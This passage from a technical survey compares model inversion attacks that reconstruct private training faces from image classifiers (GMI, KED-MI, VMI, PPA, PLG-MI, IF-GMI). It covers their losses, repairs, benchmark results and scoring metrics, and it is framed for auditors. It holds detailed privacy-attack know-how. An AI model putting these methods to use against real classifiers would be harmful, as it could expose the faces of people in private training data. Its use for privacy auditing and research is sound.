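| Prior loss | $-D(G(z))$ | $-\log D(G(z))$ | $-\log p(z)$ |
| Reward for spread | No | No | Yes |
| Cost of another image of the same person | A new search | One pass through the generator | One pass through the fitted distribution and the generator |

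The entropy term in KED-MI's generator training is instead computed from the discriminator's class probabilities, and it does not keep the latent codes apart in the second stage.

### A code with one number

Suppose the code is a single number $z$ with a standard normal prior, and the target classifier's likelihood for Alice is $e^{-(z-3)^2}$. The identity loss is then $(z-3)^2$, which is lowest at $z = 3$. Let $z^2/2$ stand in for the prior loss of all three attacks, so that they differ only in how they search.

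With $\lambda_i = 1$, GMI minimises $z^2/2 + (z-3)^2$ and finds $z = 2$, which lies between the minimum of the prior term at 0 and the minimum of the classifier term at 3.

KED-MI averages the same loss over a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2 + (\mu-3)^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}\sigma^2.$$

The first two terms are GMI's loss at $\mu$, so the best mean is again 2. The last term only adds to the loss, so the best spread is zero.

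VMI subtracts the entropy, which for a Gaussian is $\log\sigma$ plus a constant, so the part of its objective that depends on the spread is $\tfrac{3}{2}\sigma^2 - \log\sigma$. This is lowest at $\sigma^2 = 1/3$, a standard deviation of 0.58.

In practice, GMI and KED-MI use an identity weight of 100, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0.01$ in VMI. At that weight, all three attacks centre on 2.985, very close to the code the classifier scores highest. KED-MI's optimal spread is still zero, while VMI's falls to 0.07. VMI therefore gives only slightly more variety along any direction of the latent space that affects the classifier's output.

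It is much larger along directions that the classifier ignores. If the code had a second number that changed only the lighting, VMI would leave that number with its full prior spread of 1, because narrowing it would reduce entropy with no benefit. KED-MI, with the same stand-in for the prior loss, would fix the lighting at a single value.

### Does KED-MI's Gaussian collapse?

Wang and colleagues argue that, in theory, KED-MI's Gaussian collapses to a point. The average loss over a distribution of codes can't be lower than the loss of the single best code, so spreading out doesn't help unless the objective rewards it. A distribution can match the best code only if several codes have exactly the same lowest loss.

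Yet Chen and colleagues show samples with varied poses and expressions. The likely reason is that their search starts with a spread of 1 and stops after 1,500 steps, before the Gaussian has shrunk in every direction. In the example with a weight of 100, the gradient for the spread is $201\sigma$. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 removes a fifth of the spread at every step and leaves about 1% of it after 20 steps. In a direction where the loss is 1,000 times flatter, 74% of the spread remains after all 1,500 steps. Lighting and some changes of pose may well be directions of this kind. (Adam, the optimiser that Qiu and colleagues use for KED-MI, rescales each step, so the actual rates will differ.)

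The measurements suggest that much of the collapse does happen. The closest counterpart to KED-MI's search in the VMI experiments is the Gaussian with DCGAN and $\gamma = 0$. Its recall, one of the two measures of variety in the diversity score, was 0.03, compared with 0.21 for GMI. Qiu and colleagues found a recall of 0.06 for KED-MI and 0.80 for GMI. When they added the improved search of Nguyen and colleagues to both attacks, KED-MI's recall fell to zero, while GMI's rose slightly to 0.83. A search that gets closer to the optimum should leave less spread, but the improved search also changes the identity loss, which may have contributed to the drop.

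Only 2.5% of GMI's reconstructions fell close to real photographs of the target person. Its recall is high, but scattered pictures of the wrong people can also produce high recall, so the score doesn't show that GMI captures how the person's photographs vary.

An auditor who wants to report variety in KED-MI's results should run the search for another 1,500 steps to see whether $\sigma$ keeps falling. If it does, the variety came from the starting point and the stopping time, and is not evidence of how much Alice's private photographs vary.

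### Why GMI has so many different scores

The three papers that introduced these attacks all report results for GMI, and they disagree widely.

| Paper | Private data | Target classifier | GMI's attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CelebA | VGG16 / ResNet-152 / face.evoLVe | 28% / 44% / 46% |
| Chen and colleagues | CelebA | VGG16 / ResNet-152 / face.evoLVe | 21% / 32% / 31% |
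| Wang and colleagues | CelebA | VGG / ResNet-34 / ArcFace | 4% / 7% / 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MNIST, digits 5 to 9 | Small convolutional network | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues | MNIST, digits 0 to 4 | Small convolutional network | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | MNIST, all ten digits | ResNet-10 | 92% |

The difference in scoring could explain the whole gap between the first two rows. Zhang and colleagues kept the best of five starts, while Chen and colleagues averaged over five. If each start succeeded 21% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect choice among five would succeed 69% of the time, so even a weak selection rule could raise 21% to 28%. The real maximum is lower than 69% because some people are easier to reconstruct than others, and their five starts tend to succeed together. Qiu and colleagues overlook this difference in scoring when they cite the two sets of scores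 as results from the same experimental setup.

The target classifier matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues used the same implementation of GMI and the same split of CelebA for all three of their face classifiers, and the score still ranged from 4% to 21%. Their 7% is for a ResNet-34, which neither of the other papers attacked.

Missing code adds to the uncertainty about that 7%. Wang and colleagues tuned their own version of GMI over a range of settings, and they list the split, the particular trained classifier and the attack's settings as possible reasons for the discrepancy. Their formula also differs from the original. It takes the logarithm of the discriminator's score after a sigmoid, which flattens out once an image looks real, whereas the original uses the raw score and continues to reward realism. If their code follows the formula, the two versions ran slightly different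 searches.

Even with published code, you still have to choose some settings. When Struppek and colleagues ran the published KED-MI code, they used latent vectors of 150 numbers and reported that vectors of 100 numbers and other learning rates gave worse results.

The split explains much of the disagreement on MNIST, since a 6 from the public data can be mistaken for a private 0. The evaluation classifier also contributes. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on all ten digits, so it could recognize a 6 as a 6. Zhang and colleagues don't state which digits theirs covered. If it covered only the five private ones, it had to label every reconstruction as one of those, even if the image looked like a public digit. In the VMI experiment, the evaluation classifier differed from the target only in its random seed, with the same architecture and training settings, which probably raised the 92%.

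For faces, the evaluation classifiers performed about equally well on real photographs, at 96% for Zhang and colleagues and 97% for Wang and colleagues, but they may still classify blurry or distorted reconstructions differently. KNN distances are also hard to compare. For VGG16, GMI's average distance to the nearest private photograph was 2,099 in the original paper and 1,773 in the rerun by Chen and colleagues, so the rerun's reconstructions seem closer to the private data even though fewer of them counted as successes. Both groups used the face.evoLVe design, but each fine-tuned its own copy, and distances in two separately trained feature spaces may not have the same scale.

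Nguyen and colleagues reran the attacks in a single paper, but their results, 81% for KED-MI and 60% for VMI, don't show which attack is stronger because they tested each one in the setup of its original paper. They used a face.evoLVe evaluation classifier for KED-MI and a different network, IR-SE50, for VMI. The target classifiers also differed.

Comparisons within a paper are more reliable. VGG16 leaks least in both of the first two rows, for instance, although the scores themselves differ.

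### The benchmark's comparison

Qiu and colleagues ran GMI and KED-MI against the same classifiers, using the same public images and evaluation classifier, with five reconstructions per class. Their benchmark covers eight combinations of data and target.

| Private data | Target classifier | Image size | Public data | GMI | KED-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | ResNet-152 | 64 | FFHQ | 15% | 40% |
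| FaceScrub | VGG16 | 64 | FFHQ | 1% | 7% |
| FaceScrub | ResNet-152 | 224 | FFHQ | 7% | 25% |
| FaceScrub | ResNeSt-101 | 224 | FFHQ | 7% | 15% |
| FaceScrub | MaxViT | 224 | FFHQ | 2% | 11% |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | 224 | FFHQ | 5% | 17% |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | 224 | MetFaces | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Stanford Dogs (breeds) | ResNet-152 | 224 | AFHQ (dog faces) | 7% | 61% |

KED-MI performs better in every row except the one with artworks as public data, where both attacks fail. Its lead is largest for dog breeds. Soft labels may be especially useful there, because the public dogs probably include some of the private breeds or their close relatives.

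GMI and KED-MI score far below what they achieve when the private and public data both come from CelebA, and they did even worse with human judges. Qiu and colleagues showed 160 participants five private photographs of each target person and asked them to pick the three most similar reconstructions from those of a dozen attacks. The participants picked 3.5% of GMI's images and 8.4% of KED-MI's, compared with 56% of PPA's.

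VMI was too slow for the main comparison, so Qiu and colleagues tested it separately on 100 people from CelebA, with other CelebA images as public data. VMI scored 17%. The closest GMI result in the benchmark is 7%, also with CelebA as both target and public data, but for that experiment they deliberately stopped training the target classifier early. VMI is probably stronger than GMI, though the evidence is weak.

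The benchmark's 17% is also hard to reconcile with the 55% to 60% that Wang et al. and Nguyen et al. measured for VMI, since all three used StyleGAN. Differences in the target classifier and settings may explain the gap. A shared protocol removes differences in data and scoring, but it can't ensure that every attack is well tuned.

VMI is clearly the slowest of the three attacks. It took 5,910 seconds per class, compared with 78 for GMI and 73 for KED-MI. If the searches run one after another, 1,000 people would take about 68 days with VMI, 22 hours with GMI and 20 hours with KED-MI.

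VMI generates extra images quickly, but this rarely makes up for its long search. If GMI's 78 seconds cover the benchmark's usual five images, each image takes about 16 seconds, and VMI is faster only if the auditor needs more than about 380 images of the same person. KED-MI also generates extra images quickly, without the long search.

### Choosing an attack for an audit

For a classifier of small images with well-matched public data, KED-MI is the best attack to run first. It takes no longer per class than GMI and usually recovers far more. Its main inconvenience is having to train a new generator for each target classifier, because the soft labels come from the target. An owner who wants to compare ten versions of a model needs ten generators, and differences in how well they trained will add noise to the comparison.

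VMI suits that comparison better because it needs only one generator for all ten versions, although the attacker still has to fit new distributions for each. It is also the right choice when the audit is meant to measure how much the model reveals about variation within a class, since only VMI rewards varied images. Attacking a sample of twenty people takes a manageable 33 hours or so at the benchmark's speed, and the auditor can pick them at random before seeing any results. VMI's Gaussian version is a sensible default, because in the CelebA test with StyleGAN it was about as accurate as the flow version at small $\gamma$ and gave more varied images.

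GMI is mainly useful as a baseline. It is simple and most later papers report its score, so an auditor can run it to check that the data, the target classifier and the evaluation classifier behave roughly as they do in published experiments. It also has a variant for an attacker who has a blurred or masked photograph.

GMI's results also depend on tuning. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* ran it in three increasingly demanding configurations against a VGG16 that recognises animals and vehicles. GMI's overall privacy-loss score was still lower than that of another attack with a GAN prior. The paper concludes that GMI might expose more with more time and better settings.

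Whichever attack the auditor runs, they should report the average over all reconstructions as well as any best-of-five score, and state how the attack selected the best one. None of the three is strong enough to be the only test for images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the auditor should add a newer attack such as PPA.

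## Where the search fails and how later attacks repair it

Low scores for GMI, KED-MI and VMI are often due to weaknesses in the attacks themselves. Later attacks keep the two-stage design but change the loss, the classifiers that guide the search, the generator or the gradient. An auditor can check a run for signs of each weakness.

### The identity loss stops guiding the search

This failure looks like success in the log. The target probability passes 99% early on, and the identity loss drops almost to zero. The image barely changes after that, even if it shows someone of the wrong age or sex.

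GMI, KED-MI and VMI all use the loss $-\log p_y$, known as cross-entropy. The target classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, $\ell_k$ for each person $k$, then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}.$$

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to Alice's logit is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to Alice. It shrinks in magnitude from −0.5 at a probability of 50% to −0.01 at 99% and −0.0001 at 99.99%. Struppek and colleagues point out that most visible changes therefore happen while the probability is still low. If the random starting face has the wrong features, the gradient may fade before the search has corrected them.

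Nguyen and colleagues identify a second problem, which is that the search can lower cross-entropy without making the face any more like Alice's. Suppose her logit is 10 and the other 999 are all 0, which gives her a probability of 96%. Lowering the others to −5 raises it to 99.97%, although her own logit has not moved. Their logit loss rewards only the target person's logit:

$$L_{\text{logit}}(x) = -w_y^\top F(x) + \alpha\,\lVert F(x) - f_{\text{ref}}\rVert_2^2.$$

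Here $F(x)$ is the feature vector entering the classifier's last layer, and $w_y$ is that layer's weights for person $y$, so $w_y^\top F(x)$ is the logit $\ell_y$. The first term pushes the logit up equally hard whether the classifier's confidence in $y$ is 1% or 99.99%. The second term keeps the features near a reference, $f_{\text{ref}}$, which the attacker estimates from public images. Without it, the search could raise the logit by making the features larger. On the CelebA ResNet-152, the new loss raised KED-MI's attack accuracy from 81% to 92% and GMI's from 31% to 79%.

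PLG-MI, the attack in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, uses a max-margin loss instead:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\ell_y + \max_{k \neq y} \ell_k.$$

The loss's gradient is always −1 for Alice's logit and +1 for the highest logit among the other people. The search therefore moves toward Alice and away from whichever person the classifier is most likely to confuse with her.

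PPA uses the Poincaré loss. It divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values to get a list $u$, and compares this with a list $v$ that has 0.9999 for Alice and 0 for everyone else:

$$L_{\text{Poincaré}} = \operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u - v\rVert_2^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert_2^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert_2^2)}\right).$$

This is a distance in a curved space where distances grow very quickly near the edge, and $v$ lies close to the edge. If Alice's logit is 10 and the others are all 0.1 or −0.1, her probability is again about 96%, but her entry in $u$ is only 0.09, so the search still has a long way to go. Struppek and colleagues attacked a ResNeSt-101 trained on FaceScrub with PPA and scored 94% with this loss and 76% with cross-entropy.

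The Poincaré loss is a poor measure of progress. In the example it is 9.7, only slightly below its value of 9.9 when all 1,000 logits are equal. In the PLG-MI paper's experiments, the Poincaré loss stayed almost constant while the max-margin loss kept falling. An auditor who uses the Poincaré loss should also track the target logit.

The best loss depends on the attack. The PLG-MI paper reports its highest scores with max-margin loss. Qiu and colleagues compared losses within PPA and found that Poincaré loss worked best when the target classifier alone guided the search, and logit loss when extra classifiers helped guide it.

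### The image overfits the target classifier

The target classifier can give the intended person a probability near 1 even when the reconstruction shows someone else. An auditor can spot this error if another classifier trained on the same people classifies the image differently, or if the target's probability drops sharply after a slight crop.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how common this is by running 1,500 KED-MI reconstructions from a ResNet-152 through a VGG16 trained on the same private photographs. For 26.7% of them, the identity loss was low on the ResNet-152 but high on the VGG16. The generator restricts the search to faces, but some of those faces still match peculiarities of one network's weights more closely than they match the person.

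KED-MI's attack on several released models reduces this problem by averaging the models' identity losses. An attacker with only one model can create others by knowledge distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the target's outputs. Nguyen and colleagues trained three students on public images, using architectures different from the target's, and then averaged the identity loss over the target and the three students.

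The students are not trained on any private photographs, so anything they encode about Alice comes from the target. However, they are unlikely to share all of the target's quirks. The table gives attack accuracy on CelebA for each repair alone and for both together.

| Attack | Target classifier | Original | Logit loss | Distilled models | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | VGG16 | 19% | 70% | 52% | 78% |
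| GMI | ResNet-152 | 31% | 79% | 61% | 82% |
| GMI | face.evoLVe | 27% | 62% | 74% | 82% |
| KED-MI | VGG16 | 74% | 89% | 82% | 90% |
| KED-MI | ResNet-152 | 81% | 92% | 85% | 93% |
| KED-MI | face.evoLVe | 81% | 93% | 85% | 93% |
| VMI | ResNet-34 | 60% | 68% | 64% | 75% |

The distilled models add 31 to 47 points to GMI, 4 to 8 to KED-MI and 4 to VMI. With both repairs, GMI does about as well as the original KED-MI, even though GMI's generator never learns from the target's labels. Much of GMI's original weakness therefore came from its search.

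The two repairs overlap. Once KED-MI uses the logit loss, the distilled models add only about one point. The distilled models help more when the public data is a poor match for the private data. With FFHQ as public data and ResNet-152 as the target, KED-MI's attack accuracy rose from 53% to 68% with the logit loss and to 77% with both repairs.

PPA reduces overfitting without training any extra networks. At each step it randomly crops and resizes the image before passing it to the target classifier, so the latent code has to produce a face that scores well in many slightly different versions. For each person, PPA samples 2,000 codes, optimises the 200 with the highest target probabilities, and applies 100 stronger random transformations to each result. It then keeps the 50 images with the highest average probability. Struppek and colleagues show three faces that scored close to 1.0 for a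 person they did not resemble, but whose average scores fell almost to zero under these transformations.

In the same FaceScrub test, leaving out the final selection lowered PPA's attack accuracy from 94% to 80%, while leaving out the random crops lowered it by only 1.5 points. Selection doesn't improve any image, so PPA's accuracy is 94% on the best quarter of its output and 80% on all of it. An auditor should report both figures. The survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) treats such selection as a generic technique, and selection could also be added to GMI, KED-MI or VMI.

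### The generator cannot produce the right face

Sometimes the search cannot recover a person's distinctive features from any starting code. When Struppek and colleagues ran PPA with a generator trained on MetFaces, a dataset of faces from museum artworks, the attack recovered recognisable features for some people but not for others. The researchers suspect that the artworks contain too little variety.

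PPA leaves out the discriminator because a discriminator penalises images that do not look like the public data, which hinders the search when the private photographs have a different style. Adding a discriminator to PPA lowered its attack accuracy from 94% to 79%.

#### Searching inside the generator

*A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces IF-GMI, which extends the range of images that an existing generator can produce. StyleGAN2 builds an image through a series of blocks, each passing a grid of numbers, called intermediate features, to the next. PPA adjusts only the code that controls the blocks. IF-GMI starts the same way, then runs the first block and adjusts the features it outputs together with the code, computing the loss from the image that the remaining blocks produce. It then repeats this with the next block's output.

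Because the features can take values that no code would produce, the search can reach faces outside the generator's normal range, but it can also overfit more easily. If the search continued to the last block, it would be close to the 2015 search over pixels. IF-GMI therefore stops after a few blocks and limits the total change to each set of features.

Against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, with MetFaces as public data, IF-GMI reached 95% attack accuracy and PPA reached 63%. With FFHQ, which is a better match for FaceScrub, the scores were much closer, at 98% and 96%, as expected if IF-GMI's main benefit is a wider range of faces. In a separate test on 100 people from CelebA, searching the intermediate features raised accuracy from 80% to 95%. Limiting the size of those features barely changed accuracy (94.5% without the limit and 94.7% with it), so stopping early may be the more important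 safeguard.

Qiu, Fang and colleagues chose the number of blocks by trying different values on ten classes and comparing attack accuracy. A real attacker has no evaluation classifier and could not tune the attack this way, so the published scores may be slightly higher than a real attack would achieve.

#### Changing the generator

In *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) run a first attack, then fine-tune the generator on the reconstructions as stand-ins for the private photographs. The generator then produces similar faces more often, so a second search is more likely to find private faces close to them. They report improvements over the strongest attacks of the time. The method depends on the first results being roughly right, since fine-tuning on the wrong person would make that person's face more common too.

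PLG-MI changes the generator before the search. For each person in the private training data, it takes the 30 public photographs that the target classifier scores highest for that person and labels them with the person's name. It then trains a conditional generator, which receives a name as well as a latent code. The training rewards faces that the target classifier assigns to the name the generator was given. To reconstruct a person's face, the attacker fixes the name and searches only among the faces that the generator produces for it.

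On the CelebA VGG16, PLG-MI scored 97%, compared with 63% for KED-MI in the same experiment. With FFHQ as public data the scores were 89% and 34%, and with FaceScrub they were 55% and 5%. (The paper's FFHQ results for ResNet-152 are identical to its CelebA results for both attacks, probably because of a copying error.) These gains are the combined effect of the new generator, the max-margin loss and random transformations during the search.

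A PLG-MI generator can also work against more than one model. A generator trained on FaceScrub images labeled by VGG16 reached 81% against ResNet-152, while one trained with ResNet-152's own labels reached 68%. An owner comparing several versions of a classifier may therefore need only one generator.

PLG-MI did less well on larger images. Qiu, Fang and colleagues adapted it to 256 by 256 pixels and measured 76% against the FaceScrub ResNet-18, with FFHQ as public data. PPA scored 96% in the same setting.

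### The gradient is mostly noise

The pixel gradient of the identity loss usually looks like static when displayed as an image. Peng and colleagues argue in their geometric account that passing the gradient back through the generator filters out much of this noise.

Some noise still reaches the code, because noise also has a small component along the directions the generator can follow. For a StyleGAN with a 512-number code and 224-by-224 images, a random direction has an alignment score of 0.058. Gradients from an ordinary ResNet-18 scored only slightly higher, so noise may still make up much of what reaches the code.

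Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a 100-person classifier, rewarding it for gradients that lie along changes that would keep each private photograph realistic. They estimated these changes from the image decoder of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Better-aligned gradients made the classifier slightly easier to invert. The table gives the results at each level of alignment.

| Alignment score on training images | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
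|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (ordinary training) | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| 0.25 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| 0.34 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| 0.41 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Attack accuracy rose and fell in the same way on a ResNet-152, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to one model. Alignment stayed fairly steady across VGG16 classifiers with different test accuracies, so it seems to be a source of vulnerability separate from predictive power.

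An attacker cannot retrain the target, but can reduce noise in the gradient by averaging. At each step, Peng and colleagues make 50 slightly altered copies of the current image, compute the pixel gradient for each and use the mean. Averaging shrinks independent noise by a factor of about seven ($\sqrt{50}$) and preserves whatever the gradients have in common. They tested random pixel noise as one kind of alteration and small crops, flips and rotations as another.

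The table shows the effect on PPA's attack accuracy, with FFHQ as the public data. Peng and colleagues skip PPA's final selection, so these scores cover all reconstructions.

| Target classifier | Private data | PPA | With noisy copies | With transformed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CelebA | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | 82% | 84% | 94% |
| ResNeSt-50 | CelebA | 71% | 76% | 79% |
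| ResNeSt-50 | FaceScrub | 71% | 73% | 84% |

The transformed copies give the larger gains, but they also help prevent overfitting, as PPA's random crops do, so their success is weak evidence for the geometric account. The noisy copies are a more direct test of it, and their gains are only about two to five points. But both methods raised the alignment score during the search, so reducing noise probably explains part of the improvement.

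Averaging takes 1.5 to 3 times as long for PPA, and 5 to 18 times as long for the older attacks at 64 by 64 pixels. It made little difference to KED-MI, whose score changed by about a point or less in seven of eight tests. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of some low-resolution reconstructions, which the alterations make worse.

### Which attacks researchers use in 2026

Researchers usually use PPA and IF-GMI to test models on high-resolution images. Smith and colleagues used both in October 2026, attacking 100 classes per model with a StyleGAN2 generator trained on FFHQ. Zhang, Lan and colleagues also tested PPA in 2026. Both attacks are convenient for comparing many models because they can reuse one published generator against any face classifier. PPA is also fast. Struppek and colleagues needed about five minutes to produce 200 images of one person, while fitting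 VMI to one person took 35 minutes with a Gaussian and two hours with a flow.

For 64-by-64 images, Peng and colleagues used PLG-MI and versions of GMI and KED-MI that included Nguyen and colleagues' two repairs. Their version of GMI used a StyleGAN generator and reached 94% on the VGG16 classifier trained on CelebA, while their version of KED-MI used a simpler DCGAN generator and reached 60%. So an auditor who reports a score for "GMI" in 2026 should state which generator and repairs the attack used.

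Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image through many small denoising steps, have not replaced GANs in attacks on classifiers. One likely reason is that backpropagating through all those steps at every update of the search takes a lot of computation. Related attacks do use diffusion models. DiffMI uses one against face-recognition systems that output embeddings, and Liu and colleagues use one when the attacker sees only labels. They train the diffusion model on public images labelled by the target classifier, then use it to generate images with the chosen label.

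### When only probabilities or labels are visible

An attacker who can only query a model can still search a generator's latent codes without gradients, and Peng and colleagues describe several ways to do it. If the interface returns probabilities, a genetic search can keep the codes that score highest for Alice and combine or alter them to produce new candidates. RLB-MI instead uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that adjusts the code. If the interface returns only the winning label, BREP-MI generates images from codes around the current one, checks which ones the classifier labels as Alice, and moves away from the rest, towards a region where the classifier consistently labels images as Alice. LOKT uses the target's labels to train a substitute model, then runs a white-box attack on it. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes the attack harder but does not rule it out, so an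 auditor of a query-only service should test it with one of these methods as well as with a white-box attack.

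## Scoring the reconstructions

An attack produces a set of images, each labelled with the class it should show. The main score is usually attack accuracy. Other measures capture near misses, realism and variety, which attack accuracy does not, but they often rank the same attacks in a different order.

### Attack accuracy

The auditor starts by training an evaluation classifier on the private photographs. Zhang and colleagues required this classifier to differ from the target classifier and to be very accurate on real images. For faces, they used the face.evoLVe design, pretrained it on MS-Celeb-1M (a large public collection of celebrity photographs) and fine-tuned it on the 1,000 private people. The fine-tuned classifier was 96% accurate on those people.

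The auditor then resizes each reconstruction to fit the evaluation classifier and runs it through. Let $e_k(\hat x)$ be the probability that this classifier gives to class $k$ for a reconstruction $\hat x$. With $N$ reconstructions, where the $i$-th should show class $y_i$, attack accuracy is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_k e_k(\hat x_i) = y_i\Big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the most likely class is the intended one and 0 otherwise. Top-5 accuracy counts a reconstruction as a success if the intended class is among the five most likely. Guessing gives a top-5 accuracy of 0.5% with 1,000 people but 71% with seven diseases, so top-5 scores mean little when there are few classes.

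#### Why the target classifier cannot be the judge

The pixel search showed that a target classifier will accept images with no recognisable face. A classifier also has to assign every image to one of the classes it was trained on, even when none of them fits, which is why the target in Chen and colleagues' MNIST experiment classified GMI's 6s as 0s. Suppose such a 6 gets a raw score of 4 for "0", because of its closed loop, and a raw score of 0 for each of the target's other four digits, 1 to 4. The target's probability for "0" is then $e^4/(e^4+4)$, or 93%, so the attack counts as a success when the target is used to score it.

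The evaluation classifier could reject these images because it covered all ten digits. A classifier trained only on the digits 0 to 4 would probably have accepted many of them. For faces, the evaluation classifier normally covers only the people in the private data, so it has no correct label for a stranger's face either.

### A count with ten people

Suppose an audit covers ten people, with five reconstructions of each, and the numbers of reconstructions the evaluation classifier recognises per person are 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average attack accuracy is 20 successes out of 50, or 40%.

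Now suppose the attacker keeps only one image per person, the one to which the target classifier assigns the highest probability. If that image is right for six of the ten people, the score is 60%. An attacker who always picked a correct image when there was one would score 80%, since eight people have at least one success, but a real attacker cannot do this without an evaluation classifier. Selecting by the target's confidence could also score below the average, if the target is most confident about the wrong images.

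The same 50 images can therefore be scored as 40%, 60% or 80%. The average describes a typical image, while the 60% applies to an attacker who must choose one image of each person. Zhang and colleagues reported the one-image score for GMI, and Chen and colleagues reported the average.

Ten people are also too few for a precise score. Images of one person tend to succeed or fail together, so the auditor should calculate the standard error from how much the success rate varies across the ten people. This gives a standard error of about 10 points, compared with about 7 if the 50 images are treated as independent. The 95% interval is then roughly 20 points either side of 40%. Making more images of the same ten people would hardly narrow the interval.

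### Distance to the private photographs

Attack accuracy treats a near miss and a complete failure alike. Distances give a finer scale. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features in the evaluation classifier's second-to-last layer, and let $X_y$ be the private photographs of class $y$. The KNN distance and the feature distance are

$$d_{\text{KNN}} = \min_{x \in X_y} \lVert \varphi(\hat x) - \varphi(x)\rVert_2, \qquad d_{\text{feat}} = \Big\lVert \varphi(\hat x) - \frac{1}{|X_y|}\sum_{x \in X_y}\varphi(x)\Big\rVert_2.$$

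Despite its name, the KNN distance uses only the nearest photograph. It is small for a reconstruction that resembles any picture of Alice, even an unusual one in profile. The feature distance measures how far the reconstruction is from the centre of the class, so it is smaller for a reconstruction that resembles a typical picture of her.

Both can rank a meaningless image above a realistic one. These are the averages that Zhang and colleagues measured on VGG16 for an attacker with no photograph of the victim:

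| Method | Attack accuracy | KNN distance | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 0% | 2,398 | 2,256 |
| Inpainting baseline (target not used) | 0% | 2,369 | 2,425 |
| GMI | 28% | 2,099 | 2,012 |

The patterns from the pixel search are closer to the right person in feature distance than the baseline's realistic faces are, possibly because a poor image triggers the network's features only weakly. Suppose the centre of Alice's class is 3 units from zero, and a realistic face of someone else is 4 units from zero in a perpendicular direction. The two points are 5 units apart. An image that triggers no features is at zero, so it is only 3 units from the centre of Alice's class.

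The distances also cover a narrow range. GMI's KNN distance is only 11% below the baseline's, although its accuracy is 28 points higher. When Chen and colleagues tested GMI with mismatched public data, its reconstructions were slightly closer to the private photographs with FaceScrub (3,004) than with FFHQ (3,014), but its accuracy was 3% with FaceScrub and 15% with FFHQ.

#### Why distances do not transfer between networks

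Feature distances measured with different evaluation classifiers are not directly comparable, because each network has its own feature scale. Qiu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the evaluation classifier for 64-by-64 targets and an Inception-v3 for 224-by-224 targets. GMI's average distance was 2,443 with the ResNet-50 and only 135 with the Inception-v3, although its attack accuracy fell from 15% to 7%. The distance formula also varies between papers. Struppek and colleagues, for example, use the squared distance in their PPA experiments.

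FaceNet distance reduces this problem by using one fixed network for every experiment. FaceNet is a public face-recognition network that places pictures of the same person close together. The copy used in these tests was trained on VGGFace2, another public face collection. The auditor computes the KNN distance with FaceNet's features instead of the evaluation classifier's. GMI's FaceNet distance was 1.30 at the small image size and 1.33 at the large one, which fits the accuracy scores much better.

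For comparison, Struppek and colleagues report baseline scores for the real photographs in each dataset, 0.63 for FaceScrub and 0.66 for CelebA. Against a ResNeSt-101 trained on FaceScrub, PPA scored 0.72 with FFHQ as public data and 0.98 with MetFaces.

A reconstruction can score better than the baseline without being an especially faithful copy. In *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) ran PPA against a CelebA classifier trained with label smoothing, which sets the training target slightly below full confidence, and measured an average FaceNet distance of 0.61. A clear frontal face may be closer to most of a person's photographs than those photographs, with their odd angles and lighting, are to each other. FaceNet distance also works only for faces, so an audit of a dog-breed or X-ray classifier needs a different fixed network.

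#### Comparing pixels

Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, compares a reconstruction with one particular photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a closer match. Zhang and colleagues reported PSNR only for attacks that start from a blurred or masked photograph, where there is an obvious original to compare with. On VGG16 with the centre mask, GMI scored 27.6 dB, a typical error of about 11 brightness levels per pixel. The pixel search scored 18.7 dB, or about 30 levels.

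PSNR is a poor guide to whether an attack exposes someone's identity. It penalises a recognisable face that is shifted a few pixels or turned slightly, and it rewards an accurate background. In the centre-mask test, the inpainting baseline had a PSNR of 25.5, only two points below GMI, but its attack accuracy was 34% against GMI's 78%. With the face T mask, GMI had a lower PSNR on face.evoLVe than on VGG16 (25.8 against 26.8) but a higher attack accuracy (64% against 58%).

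### Realism and variety

FID compares the reconstructions as a group with the private photographs as a group. The auditor runs both sets through an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and summarises the features of each set by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g\rVert_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

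For a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If a feature averages 5 in both sets, but its standard deviation is 2 for the photographs and 0.5 for the reconstructions, the FID is $(2-0.5)^2 = 2.25$. The score therefore gets worse when the reconstructions vary less than the photographs, even if each one looks real.

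FID ignores the class labels, so swapping an attack's reconstructions of two people would not change its score. FID also tends to be higher with fewer images. Wang and colleagues warn that their FIDs for VGG and ArcFace, which cover 20 people, are not comparable with those in their main table, which cover 100.

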